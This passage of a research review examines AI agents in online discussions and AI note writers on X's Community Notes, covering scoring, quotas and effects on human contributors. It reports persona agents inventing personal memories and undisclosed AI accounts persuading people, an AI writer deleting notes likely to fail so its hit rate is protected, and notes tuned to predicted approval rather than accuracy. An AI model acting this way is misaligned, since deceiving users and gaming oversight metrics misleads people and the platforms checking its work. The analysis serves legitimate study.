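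*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a workshop paper by Lee and Lee on the same participants, describes how people explained their reactions. Those who found the agents repetitive or scripted often took their agreement for coordination and held firmly to their own opinions. Some people who had two agents on their side dismissed them as "yes-men" and gave the dissenter more credit for being independent.

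Participants rated the agents higher in chats with a single opponent, but those ratings average all three agents, two of which were on the participant's side. Rated on its own, the dissenter scored slightly lower than the other two. Lee and Lee conclude in their discussion that people generally trusted a dissenter more, but the ratings do not show this. A simpler explanation is that people like agents that agree with them.

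An operator who runs several accounts that agree with each other could therefore make readers less sure of a fact, but could not count on them believing the operator's version instead. Repeating the same argument from every account may even backfire, but this gives readers little protection because a language model can easily vary its arguments.

### Diversity of opinion in mixed discussions

Agents that talk among themselves write more similar comments than people do. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had GPT-5.2 agents write 15 new comments for each of 120 Reddit threads. The average similarity between comments, measured with embeddings, was 0.225 for the original human comments and 0.541 for "generic" agents, which had no assigned character. Giving agents personas, with an age group, a gender and a writing style based on real Reddit users, lowered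 the figure to 0.458, still about twice the human level.

The agents were also more polite. An automated toxicity score averaged 0.108 for the human comments and between 0.028 and 0.035 for the AI ones. When the researchers made female personas more common in technology threads, the discussion focused more on usability and caregiving but did not become more varied overall.

If agents repeat one another like this, they may also narrow discussions that include people. The researchers tested this on a discussion site they built, with 221 students from a marketing course at a US university who took part for extra credit over four days in November 2026. The topic was Thanksgiving memories and traditions. The site placed each student in whichever of nine threads had the fewest participants. Three threads had no AI, three had generic agents and three had persona agents. After every two human comments,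 one agent got a chance to reply, so about a third of the comments in the mixed threads came from AI. The site didn't label AI accounts, but the consent form told all students that agents might take part.

| | No AI | Generic AI | Persona AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
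| Replies to AI, per student | | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Students who posted more than once | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Average similarity of students' posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "Felt heard" (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Thought someone was an AI | 61% | 66% | 64% |

The human posts became more varied when agents were present, even though the agents' own writing tends to be uniform. The agents' questions may be part of the reason, since more than half of the comments from both kinds of agent contained one. For example, when one student recalled the family dog eating the holiday meal, a generic agent asked whether enough was left to salvage dinner. The student came back to continue the story, and an answer to a question like that is unlikely to resemble anyone else's post.

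This result should be treated with caution because the similarity figures average only three threads per condition, with the first 15 human posts taken from each, so one unusual thread could move the average noticeably. The human-only threads also had much less variety than the Reddit threads in the simulation (similarity of 0.40 against 0.225), presumably because students from one course were answering one prompt about Thanksgiving, and a discussion that starts out narrow is easier to broaden. Finally, a wider range of Thanksgiving stories does not show that the range of opinions widened.

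The fall in unanswered posts is unsurprising, since the researchers had set up the agents to reply. Students in the mixed threads did not write noticeably more and were no more likely to post a second time. Chakraborty and colleagues note that students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and that nobody in the human-only threads got one that fast. But if quick replies had kept many students in the discussion, a larger share should have posted twice in the mixed threads.

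With generic agents, students also replied to one another about a quarter less often. They wrote more replies in total, but nearly half went to agents. The agents may have begun to crowd out conversation between students, though with only three threads the drop could also be chance. Persona agents had no such effect.

The persona agents' more personal style made them less honest. They used "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments and told stories about experiences that no language model has had. The Zurich accounts did the same on r/ChangeMyView. The stakes were lower in this experiment, and everyone had been warned that AI might be present, but the students still could not tell which memories were real. Most students in the human-only threads thought they had been talking to an AI.

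### A bot that supplies missing arguments

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*, tested an agent in discussions of whether healthcare should use AI, a policy question on which people may have a position to defend. They ran two preregistered experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK, who talked for ten minutes in groups of four or five.

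The researchers first asked 66 experts for arguments and compiled a list. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the discussion with the list, picked an argument that nobody had mentioned and posted it with the words "Have you considered". The bot was always called Alex, but its label varied at random between groups. The second experiment had four versions:

| Label | Arguments per group | Effect on arguments per person | Effect on feeling represented |
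|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 | | |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | +0.23 | −0.19 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and the counts leave out the bot's own messages. GPT-4o did the counting, and human coders agreed with it on 80% of the comments they checked.

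The bot broadened the discussion when it appeared as a moderator. As an ordinary participant, it had a clear effect in the first experiment (+0.16) but none in the second. Its messages came from the same list in every version, so people seem to have paid more attention when the sender was a moderator. But the site also highlighted the moderator's messages in orange, so the effect of the title's authority can't be separated from that of the messages' visibility.

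The bot was an AI participant even when it was labelled "Moderator", because it added new arguments to the discussion. It posted three arguments in each session, and groups ended up with one or two more than they would otherwise have had. Some of that gain may come from people adopting arguments the bot had just posted.

Vuk and colleagues conclude that disclosing that the bot was an AI did not weaken its effect. They found no significant difference between the two moderator labels, but the estimated effect was about a third smaller with the AI label, and the experiment could not rule out a moderate loss. The bot still worked when labelled as an AI, which shows that a bot can be useful without passing for a person.

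People were less pleased with the bot than one would expect from the argument counts. In the second experiment, they felt less well represented in three of the four versions, and in all four they thought members had a less equal opportunity to contribute, although actual participation was no less balanced. The groups of five had only ten minutes for their discussion, and the bot's suggestions did not always fit what they were talking about.

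### Whether AI keeps people away

Adding AI agents to a platform could widen the range of arguments but drive away people who do not want to talk with machines present. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) looked for this "AI penalty" in a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 adults in Germany.

Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in running a public discussion, such as checking facts, summarising contributions or detecting disruption. The survey randomly assigned three of the tasks to an AI and three to people. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in joining such a session and rated how fair, trustworthy and open to different views it seemed. They were less willing to join when an AI did the work, and expected the discussion to be worse.

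The penalty was smaller among people who saw benefits in AI for society or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and larger among those who saw risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation that does not follow the familiar ones of education and income. This divide could also narrow the range of opinion, because if people who distrust AI stay away, the views that go with that distrust will be missing. Bots that post arguments from a list cannot fully replace those views.

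But the survey was about facilitators, and people might react differently to an AI that comments. They might mind it less, because they can ignore it or argue with it, whereas an AI that summarises a discussion has power over everyone's contributions. They might also mind it more, if they came to hear from other people. The sessions in the survey were also hypothetical, and people who say they would be less interested may still turn up when the topic matters to them.

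The group experiments do not show whether people would choose to join, and return to, a forum that admits AI participants. Vuk and colleagues found that groups carried on much as usual when the bot had an AI label, but their participants had already signed up and were being paid. The students in the Thanksgiving threads were earning course credit. They rated their willingness to take part again at an average of 4.0 out of 7 without AI, 4.1 with generic agents and 3.6 with persona agents, but these differences were too small to be reliable. A proper test would let people choose between two forums that differ only in whether they admit AI participants, then count how many people join each one and how many come back.

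### Why the results differ

Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of agents disrupted agreement, and Chakraborty and colleagues report that agents made discussion more varied. These may be the same effect. In the tangram group where a third of the members were agents, and in the Thanksgiving threads where AI wrote a third of the comments, similarity was roughly a quarter lower than without AI, and both teams used the same embedding model. Lower similarity counted as failure in the tangram game because players earned money for agreeing, but as breadth in the threads because the students had no reason to agree. The comparison is loose because the tangram measure includes the agents' own sentences, but it suggests that before judging agents' effects, a platform should decide whether it wants people to explore a question or settle it.

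Lee and Lee found that the number of opposing agents mattered for factual claims but not for preferences. A tangram description is neither a factual claim nor a preference, and most contested questions on a forum mix facts with values, so none of these results transfers directly to forums.

The agents' share of the group and their similarity to one another are harder to compare across experiments. Vuk and colleagues used one bot that spoke three times, while Chen and colleagues had up to 18 copies of one model. A forum where agents run on many different models might not converge on a single way of speaking to the same extent. But a single operator can easily fill a thread with copies of one model, and delegates that vote for absent users may also share one.

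"Disclosure" also means different things in these studies. Chen and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues told everyone that AI might be present without saying where. In threads that had no AI, 61% of students still suspected one, so comparing threads with and without agents shows the effect of what the agents wrote, but not of believing that they were there. Vuk and colleagues assigned the label at random, so they could measure its effect. Their result is therefore better evidence on disclosure than the lower willingness that Chen and colleagues found towards partners whom people only guessed to be AI.

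None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether people get used to agents, tire of them or leave. The longest ran for four days, and students could finish the discussion part in six minutes. Any crowding out of human contributions would take longer to appear, and measuring it requires records of what people contributed to a live platform before and after AI participants joined.

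## AI writers on X's Community Notes

X publishes the notes and ratings of Community Notes, so outsiders can follow AI participants on a live platform for months at a time. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI agents have been able to write notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that by June 2026 a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that all users could see. They built that writer and work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

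### How a note becomes visible

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software codes as 1, 0.5 and 0. The bridging algorithm then looks for the set of numbers that best reproduces all of these ratings. In the form given in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), it predicts the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* like this:

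predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how favourable ratings are in general.
- *i*ᵤ, the rater intercept, is high for lenient raters who call most notes helpful.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, the rater factor and note factor, place raters and notes on one scale. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
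- *i*ₙ, the note intercept, is the helpfulness left over once leniency and shared viewpoint have explained what they can.

The software infers the scale from which raters agree with each other, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative factors correspond to left-leaning raters and positive factors to right-leaning raters.

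A note's status depends on its intercept. At 0.40 or more, the note becomes "Currently Rated Helpful" and X shows it under the post. At −0.08 or less, it becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Notes in between stay at "Needs More Ratings", and most notes remain there permanently. X runs additional scorers and filters on top of this core model.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, no rater is unusually lenient or harsh, and raters fall into a left camp with factor −1 and a right camp with factor +1. Two notes receive these ratings:

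| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left camp | 81 of 90 say helpful | 8 of 10 say helpful |
| Right camp | 1 of 10 says helpful | 8 of 10 say helpful |
| Overall support | 82% | 80% |
| Note factor | −0.4 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shown on X | No | Yes |

With two camps, the model can match each camp's average rating exactly. The note intercept is then the midpoint of the two averages minus the overall mean, which is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 − 0.3 = 0.2 for note A and (0.8 + 0.8)/2 − 0.3 = 0.5 for note B. Note A's lower intercept keeps it hidden, even though it has 82 supporters and note B, which is shown, has only 16.

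The algorithm also penalizes large values, which matters when only one camp rates a note. The penalty is proportional to the square of each number, with a weight of 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. If a hundred left-leaning raters all call a note helpful and nobody else rates it, its ratings are 0.7 above the mean. The model can attribute that difference to the note's quality (its intercept) or to its appeal to the left (its factor). Because the penalty weight is five times as large for quality, the model attributes five-sixths of the 0.7 to appeal, which leaves a note intercept of about 0.12. Unanimous support from one side therefore can't get a note shown, no matter how many people give it.

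The penalty also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. In practice, a note needs about 10 ratings to be labelled helpful and 5 to be labelled not helpful, according to Miller's team. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings.

New raters may be a weak point. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains that the model places them near the centre of its viewpoint scale until they have rated enough notes to show which side they lean towards. Approval from a group of new accounts could therefore look like approval from neutral people, unless X's other filters catch it.

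None of these numbers measures whether a note is true, so a false note can pass if both camps believe it, and a true note will fail if one camp rejects it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fitted a similar model to X's data from June 2026 and found that the intercept, which summarizes raters' opinions, separates published notes from rejected ones, as the rule intends.

### How an AI writer gets in

On 1 July 2025, X announced that it was opening note writing to AI. It promised that AI notes would appear only "if found helpful by people from different perspectives" (quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). AI agents can propose notes, but people rate them. X accepted the first AI writer that September.

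An operator first needs an X account that is not already a contributor. The account writes practice notes, which collect no ratings, and X runs three automatic checks on the latest 50:

- At least 95% must have links that work.
- At least 98% must get past a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- A small language model called ClaimOpinion scores how likely people are to find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

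An account can pass all three checks with false notes, because a working link may not support the note's claim and the ClaimOpinion score predicts how raters will react. The checks are also fairly easy to pass. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 5 failed the ClaimOpinion check, 13 never wrote 50 notes, and 15 passed but never published anything. The other 32 published notes, and 19 of those accounts are still active.

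Contributors see purple text on the rating form when an AI wrote the note. The people who awarded deltas to the Zurich accounts did not know they were judging an AI's writing. The label means that no comparison of AI and human notes on X is blind, and a rater's general opinion of AI may influence the rating.

AI writers also have fewer options than people. Human contributors can write a note that classifies a post as "not misleading", and 17.6% of human notes do so. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) points out that the interface doesn't let AI writers do this.

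#### Which posts AI writers see

People can write a note on any post at any time, but AI writers choose posts from four feeds, which X fills according to how many users seem to want a note. Users can request one explicitly with the "Request a Community Note" button, or signal interest implicitly, for example by replying to ask X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true.

| Feed | What puts a post in it | Posts per day | Median age of post | Share of posts with helpful human notes that it covers |
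|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests | 428 | 10 hours | 24% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10 hours | 53% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 9 hours | 70% |
| XXL | One implicit signal | 24,389 | 3 hours | 73% |

X also weighs how often a user's past requests led to helpful notes, which helps explain why two feeds can have the same description. New AI writers get only the Small feed. To use the others, a writer must have written at least 100 notes, with a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% of its notes rated not helpful. For the XXL feed, the writer's helpful notes must also outnumber its rejected ones by 100 over the past 90 days. Beginners therefore see posts late, often after people have already written about them.

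#### How the quota works

The hit rate also determines how many notes an AI writer may submit each day:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all counted notes

Over a 14-day window, X excludes notes with no verdict and fewer than 10 ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people saw.

Take a writer that submits 40 notes a day, or 560 in two weeks. Suppose 160 of them have no verdict and too few ratings to count. Of the remaining 400, contributors have rated 60 helpful and 8 not helpful, and the other 332 are undecided. The hit rate is (60 − 8)/400 = 13%. For rates between 10% and 15%, the daily quota is 50 + 3,000 × (hit rate − 0.10), which gives this writer 140 notes a day. (X uses the rate over the last 100 notes instead if that is higher. The example assumes it isn't.)

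If the eight notes rejected over the two weeks had stayed undecided, the hit rate would have been 15% and the quota 200 notes a day, 60 more than it was. The formula reaches its maximum of 500 at a 20% hit rate, but X also limits every writer to five times its recent daily average, so this writer could still submit only 200. A writer's limit drops to 2 notes a day if contributors reject at least 8 of its last 10 notes that got a verdict.

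AI writers face a stricter standard than people do. Among human notes with a verdict or at least 10 ratings, 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful, which gives a hit rate (helpful minus not helpful) of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

The quota controls how many drafts contributors see, but a draft can do damage even if they never approve it. In October 2025 a proposed AI note falsely claimed that MSNBC footage of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. The note never became public, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote about it in a post that was later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

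### Inside the Community Writer

The Community Writer is the SpaceXAI team's own AI writer and by far the largest user of the interface. Miller and his colleagues state that it has no private access to note writing and faces the same admission checks and quota as other AI writers. It is open-source, so outsiders can inspect its five-stage design.

**Choosing posts.** A classifier called the Notable Post Model uses a post's text, engagement figures and author history to predict whether the post will get a helpful note from anyone. The newest promising posts go first, so a backlog does not delay them.

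To draft a note, two versions of Grok search the web and X for information about the post. One is a standard model with long instructions, and SpaceXAI trained the other further on what contributors had found helpful. Either can decline to write. The software takes up to three drafts from each and keeps the one with the best ClaimOpinion score.

Three filters then screen the surviving drafts. The first predicts whether contributors will find the note helpful. The second compares the note with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures to avoid repeating a mistake. The third checks the note against screenshots of the post and of every page the note cites. For example, if a note claims that a video shows an older event, the cited page must contain the same footage.

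If the AI writer processes a new post but produces no note, it can try again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested sources. If a submitted note has not reached "helpful" status after one hour, and again after three, the writer drafts a new version and submits it only if it differs enough from the original.

Every 60 seconds the software checks the ratings, broken down by left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. It can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks almost certain to fail. A deleted note still counts as submitted but can no longer be rejected, which protects the hit rate.

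From 2 to 29 June 2026, these stages reduced the XXL feed as follows:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Appeared in the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the Notable Post Model | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted for rating | 8,981 |
| Ended up with a helpful note | 946 |

About one post in 720 got a visible note from the Community Writer. Most of the filtering is based on predicted approval. The writing models research the claims and the screenshot filter checks sources. But even a well-sourced note wastes quota if the two camps will never agree on the subject, so the system has good reason to avoid writing it. The Notable Post Model discards about a quarter of the XXL posts on which people wrote helpful notes.

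### Whether AI notes do better than human notes

R Street, a US think tank, analysed X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that AI notes became visible twice as often as human ones. Li and Bakker, two MIT researchers, built their own AI writer, ran it from November 2025 to January 2026, and found that its notes became visible less often than human notes on the same set of posts.

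| | R Street | Li and Bakker |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 31,464 from 24 accounts | 1,614 from one writer |
| Human notes | 392,451, on any post | 1,332, on posts the AI also covered |
| AI notes rated helpful | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Human notes rated helpful | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Helpful share of AI notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 92% |
| Helpful share of human notes with a verdict | 68.5% | 81% |

(The last two figures for Li and Bakker follow from the rates of helpful and not helpful notes that they report.)

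The human rates explain much of the contradiction. Human notes succeeded 8.9% of the time across the platform but 18.0% on posts that Li and Bakker's writer had picked from X's feed. AI writers work only on posts that users have flagged, which tend to be ones where people want a note and enough of them will rate it. Human contributors also write about obscure posts, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam. R Street's AI writers succeeded at almost exactly the same rate as people do on flagged posts, so R Street's main result could come largely from which posts AI writers see. The match doesn't prove this, because the 24 accounts may have chosen different posts from Li and Bakker's single writer.

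R Street's own numbers support this. About 20% of AI notes received a verdict, compared with 13% of human notes. That difference explains more of the twofold gap than AI notes' higher success rate among notes with a verdict.

R Street prefers 88.8% and 68.5% as measures of quality because they exclude notes that too few people rated. But they also exclude notes that X's polarisation filter blocked because their support came from one side, and those notes failed by the system's own standard. AI notes still have an advantage on this measure in Li and Bakker's data, though it is about half as large. AI notes do seem to be rejected less often, even on similar posts.

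#### The timing problem

Li and Bakker's AI notes were at a disadvantage because the AI writer could not see a post until enough users had flagged it. On posts that received both kinds of note, people had written 66% of their notes before the AI wrote its own. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

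The comparison of AI and human notes on the "same posts" also uses different sets of posts. Only 814 of the 1,597 posts had a human note, but the AI rate of 13.1% includes the other 783. Human contributors may have seen some of those and decided they weren't worth a note.

Li and Bakker tried several ways to make the comparison fairer:

| Notes compared | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
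|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Same post, written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The human advantage disappears among notes with at least 30 ratings. This comparison is imperfect because notes that attract that many ratings may be better to begin with, and the cut-off removes more AI notes than human ones. Matching notes by time is cleaner, but it leaves only 190 AI notes and 215 human ones.

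Scores recalculated using only raters who had judged every note on a post averaged 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes, a statistically reliable but small difference. Individual ratings favoured the AI notes more clearly. On average, 80% of left-leaning raters rated an AI note helpful, compared with 68% for a human note. The figures were 90% and 77% among neutral raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters.

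Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes have higher underlying quality, but their direct comparisons suggest that the AI writer was only about as good as the people who wrote on the same posts. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest. When every post counted equally, the AI note had the higher platform score in 46% of pairs. That performance is impressive for an AI writer that two researchers built on a limited budget, but it falls short of the doubling that R Street reports.

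#### What X's own figures add

Li and Bakker tested one AI writer and cite Gong and Wu's May 2026 study, *Characterizing AI fact-checkers and their contributions on Community Notes*, for a description of the others. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, also from May 2026, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of that month. According to Miller's team, Indicator also found that AI writers had higher average and median success rates than people.

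X's figures for June are consistent with this. The Community Writer submitted 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became helpful, so its notes succeeded about 1.6 times as often as everyone else's combined, though again it chose which posts to write about. The team also compared writers on only those notes that had received a verdict, been deleted or received enough ratings. The Community Writer came first, but its lead over other AI writers was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037), and the paper does not control for the different feeds that AI writers use.

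Across the four main feeds, the Community Writer produced a helpful note on about 9% of the posts it wrote on, half the rate R Street found for AI notes up to March. The rates are not strictly comparable, because one counts posts and the other counts notes. But the Community Writer wrote on more than 37,000 posts in four weeks, more than all AI writers together had covered in the seven months R Street studied, and a writer that expands this fast is bound to run out of easy posts.

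### What raters like and dislike in AI notes

AI notes cite more sources than human notes. In R Street's data, every AI note had at least one link, compared with 88% of human notes. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes. It linked to posts on X in 4.2% of its notes, compared with 18.7% of human notes. Li and Bakker found credibility ratings for the sites behind only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human ones, and among those the AI's sources scored higher on average. A link to X isn't necessarily a weak source, since the original post may be the best evidence that a video has the wrong caption.

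Raters were also less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased. This matters under a bridging algorithm because a sarcastic remark can turn one camp of raters against a note even when its facts are right.

The most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. In R Street's data, 51% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes gave this reason, compared with 42% for human notes. Li and Bakker found the same pattern on posts that had both AI and human notes. R Street describes an AI note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Another note said a public figure was at a conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there. R Street reports that Nathan Young, who ran the writer behind the first published AI note and describes its launch in *World's First AI Community Note*, had the same trouble early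 on and added a stronger filter for satire.

R Street's figures seem to contradict this, since 26% of AI notes on satire became visible, compared with only 7% of human ones. But R Street sorted notes into topics by searching their text for keywords, so the satire figure covers AI notes whose writers noticed the joke, and those whose writers missed it were counted under other topics.

It is also uncertain whether AI is good at spotting fake images. AI writers labelled posts as manipulated media in 39% of their notes, three times as often as people. R Street attributes this to a natural advantage in detection, but the figure doesn't show whether the labels were correct. Li and Bakker found little or no advantage for their writer on posts about AI-generated content, though they note that it lacked specialised detection tools.

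These comparisons all rely on raters' opinions, and none of the three teams had experts check whether the AI notes were accurate. Li and Bakker's closest evidence is that raters who disliked a note called it incorrect about as often for AI notes (24%) as for human ones (23%). Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but it predates AI writers. Those human notes may have been accurate partly because their authors knew the subject, so the finding might not apply to a writer trained to predict approval.

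### Speed and coverage

R Street found that AI notes took about as long as human notes to get a verdict, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours. These times are measured from the note's submission, so they do not show how long a misleading post had already been spreading.

Li and Bakker's writer usually reached posts late, but the Community Writer usually reaches them early because its record gives it access to the XXL feed, where a tenth of the posts are nine minutes old or less. When it and another writer proposed notes on the same post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes that were later deleted. Its notes received 55% of all views of helpful notes. An AI writer's speed therefore depends more on how soon X lets it see a post than on how fast it writes.

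AI notes also reach posts that would otherwise have none. In June, no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a helpful note, and no AI had proposed one on 30%. These figures exclude collaborative notes, a pilot scheme in which an AI drafts a note and contributors' feedback helps improve it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this scheme. Counting all writers, the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between the launch of the interface and September 2026.

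Miller and his colleagues interpret the 42% as posts where human contributors saw the AI note, approved of it and decided not to write another. Some probably did, but others may never have seen the post, or may have been about to write a note when the AI's appeared, and the figure would be the same in each case.

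## What happened to human contributors on Community Notes

People write Community Notes without pay, and most of their notes never appear on X. AI writers could help by covering posts that nobody has time for. They could also crowd people out by covering posts that people would have written about and by taking up raters' attention that human notes need. It is hard to tell which has happened because researchers must estimate how many notes people would have written if X had not admitted AI writers. This is difficult partly because people were already gradually leaving before the first AI writer was introduced in September 2025.

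### The decline before AI writers

Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, tracked contributors using X's public data. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later. That fell to 31% for those who started in the second half of 2024. Newcomers also became less likely to write a second note. According to an article by Mantzarlis in Indicator, 67% of those who started in January 2024 wrote another note within four months of their first, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025.

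One possible cause is Grok, X's chatbot, which users have been able to summon in replies since March 2025. Someone who doubts a post can ask Grok about it instead of requesting or writing a note. This would be separate from any effect of AI note writers, because Grok's replies are not notes.

Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested this idea in *From Notes to Bots* (2026). According to Indicator, they used the three months before Grok's arrival to project participation without it, then compared the projection with actual participation over the next three months. Note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell by a statistically significant amount.

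This method attributes to Grok the effects of anything else that changed in those months. For example, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that an outage in May 2025 briefly removed all notes from X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Unless Zhou and Hou excluded those days, the outage caused part of the drop they measured. Three months is also a short period for projecting a trend, especially when retention was already getting worse.

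The number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% overall, but the average number writing in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025, according to Indicator. Growth in one of the larger communities is hard to explain if Grok was the main cause of the decline.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool, on X between February and September 2025. They also found that proposed notes dropped substantially after Grok arrived. They suspect that chatbots are replacing notes, but say their data do not show cause and effect.

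Speed is an obvious reason to ask Grok instead of waiting for a note. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. Only 968 of the posts had a visible note, and 84.4% had no note, visible or not. Contributors may never have meant to cover those posts, or they may have skipped them because Grok had already answered. It seems likely that Grok's replies replaced some notes, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

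### Human notes since September 2025

R Street Institute counted about 54,000 to 70,000 human-written notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, and concluded that AI did not appear to be displacing human writers. March had the lowest count, but R Street downloaded its data on 23 March, so that month was incomplete. The number of human-written notes per day rose from about 2,000 in September to almost 2,500 in February.

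These counts are approximate. The monthly figures add up to 440,130 human notes, 12% more than the total R Street gives elsewhere in the study. R Street also identified AI notes by the type of account that posted them, so its human figures for February and March may include some collaborative notes, which begin with an AI draft. Neither problem is large enough to hide a collapse in the number of notes people wrote.

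A steady total does not rule out crowding out, because people might have written more without AI writers. The series begins in the month AI writers arrived, so it has no earlier period for comparison. AI writers were also still minor contributors at the time, with 12.7% of notes in March. In June, the Community Writer, an AI writer run by X's parent company, wrote 41% alone.

Over four weeks in June, the Community Writer proposed about 40,000 notes, of which about 3,600 became visible, according to Miller and colleagues. These were 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of all visible ones. By a rough estimate, then, everyone else proposed about 58,000 notes, of which about 3,400 became visible.

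| | Human notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | All notes except the Community Writer's, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written per day | 1,900–2,200 | about 2,100 |
| Visible per day | 172 | about 120 |
| Share that became visible | 8.9% | about 6% |

The first column shows a range because R Street gives two totals. The June figures could be up to 10% higher, because the Community Writer sometimes submitted two notes on one post. They also include other AI writers, so the human figures must be lower than the totals shown.

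People still seem to be writing about as many notes as before, but fewer of those notes reach readers. The number of visible human notes appears to have fallen by about 30%, or by more when notes from other AI writers are excluded.

A second calculation suggests a smaller fall. Miller and colleagues report that X showed 86% more new notes per day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, everyone else was producing 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 of the earlier total, a drop of 11%. The size of the fall is uncertain because the two estimates use different baselines and the first combines numbers from two teams that may not count notes in the same way.

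AI writers may not have caused the fall, but even if they caused all of the larger one, they added more notes than they displaced. The Community Writer produced about 130 visible notes a day in June, while everyone else produced about 50 fewer a day than before. X's users see more notes than they did a year ago, and fewer of them are written by people.

#### The missing comparison

Miller and colleagues call AI writing "additive" because 42% of the posts with a helpful note in June had notes only from AI, and 30% had notes only from people. These figures do not show how many of the AI-only posts people would have written notes for if AI had not done so first.

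X could measure how many human notes AI writers displace by withholding a random sample of flagged posts from all AI writers for a few weeks. If people wrote more notes on those posts than on similar ones that AI writers could see, the difference would be the number displaced. The test would be easy to run because X already controls which posts go into the feeds. It would miss slower effects, such as contributors leaving because they no longer feel needed.

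### Competition for raters

AI agents can write notes but cannot rate them, so every AI note adds to the work of human raters. Mantzarlis warned in Indicator in 2025 that AI notes could lengthen the backlog raters already had. Fewer human notes would then get enough ratings to become visible, and people whose notes never appeared would have less reason to keep writing them.

The June estimate fits the first half of this prediction. AI notes received about 5% of all ratings in the period that R Street studied, and the Community Writer alone received 22% in June. If the total number of ratings stayed the same, other notes lost nearly a fifth of theirs. But the success rate of human notes may also be lower because people are left with harder posts, since the Community Writer looks for posts on which a note is likely to succeed and often writes one first.

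AI notes receive fewer ratings for each one that becomes visible. R Street divided all the ratings that each group's notes received by the number of those notes that became visible, and got 304 for AI notes and 908 for human notes.

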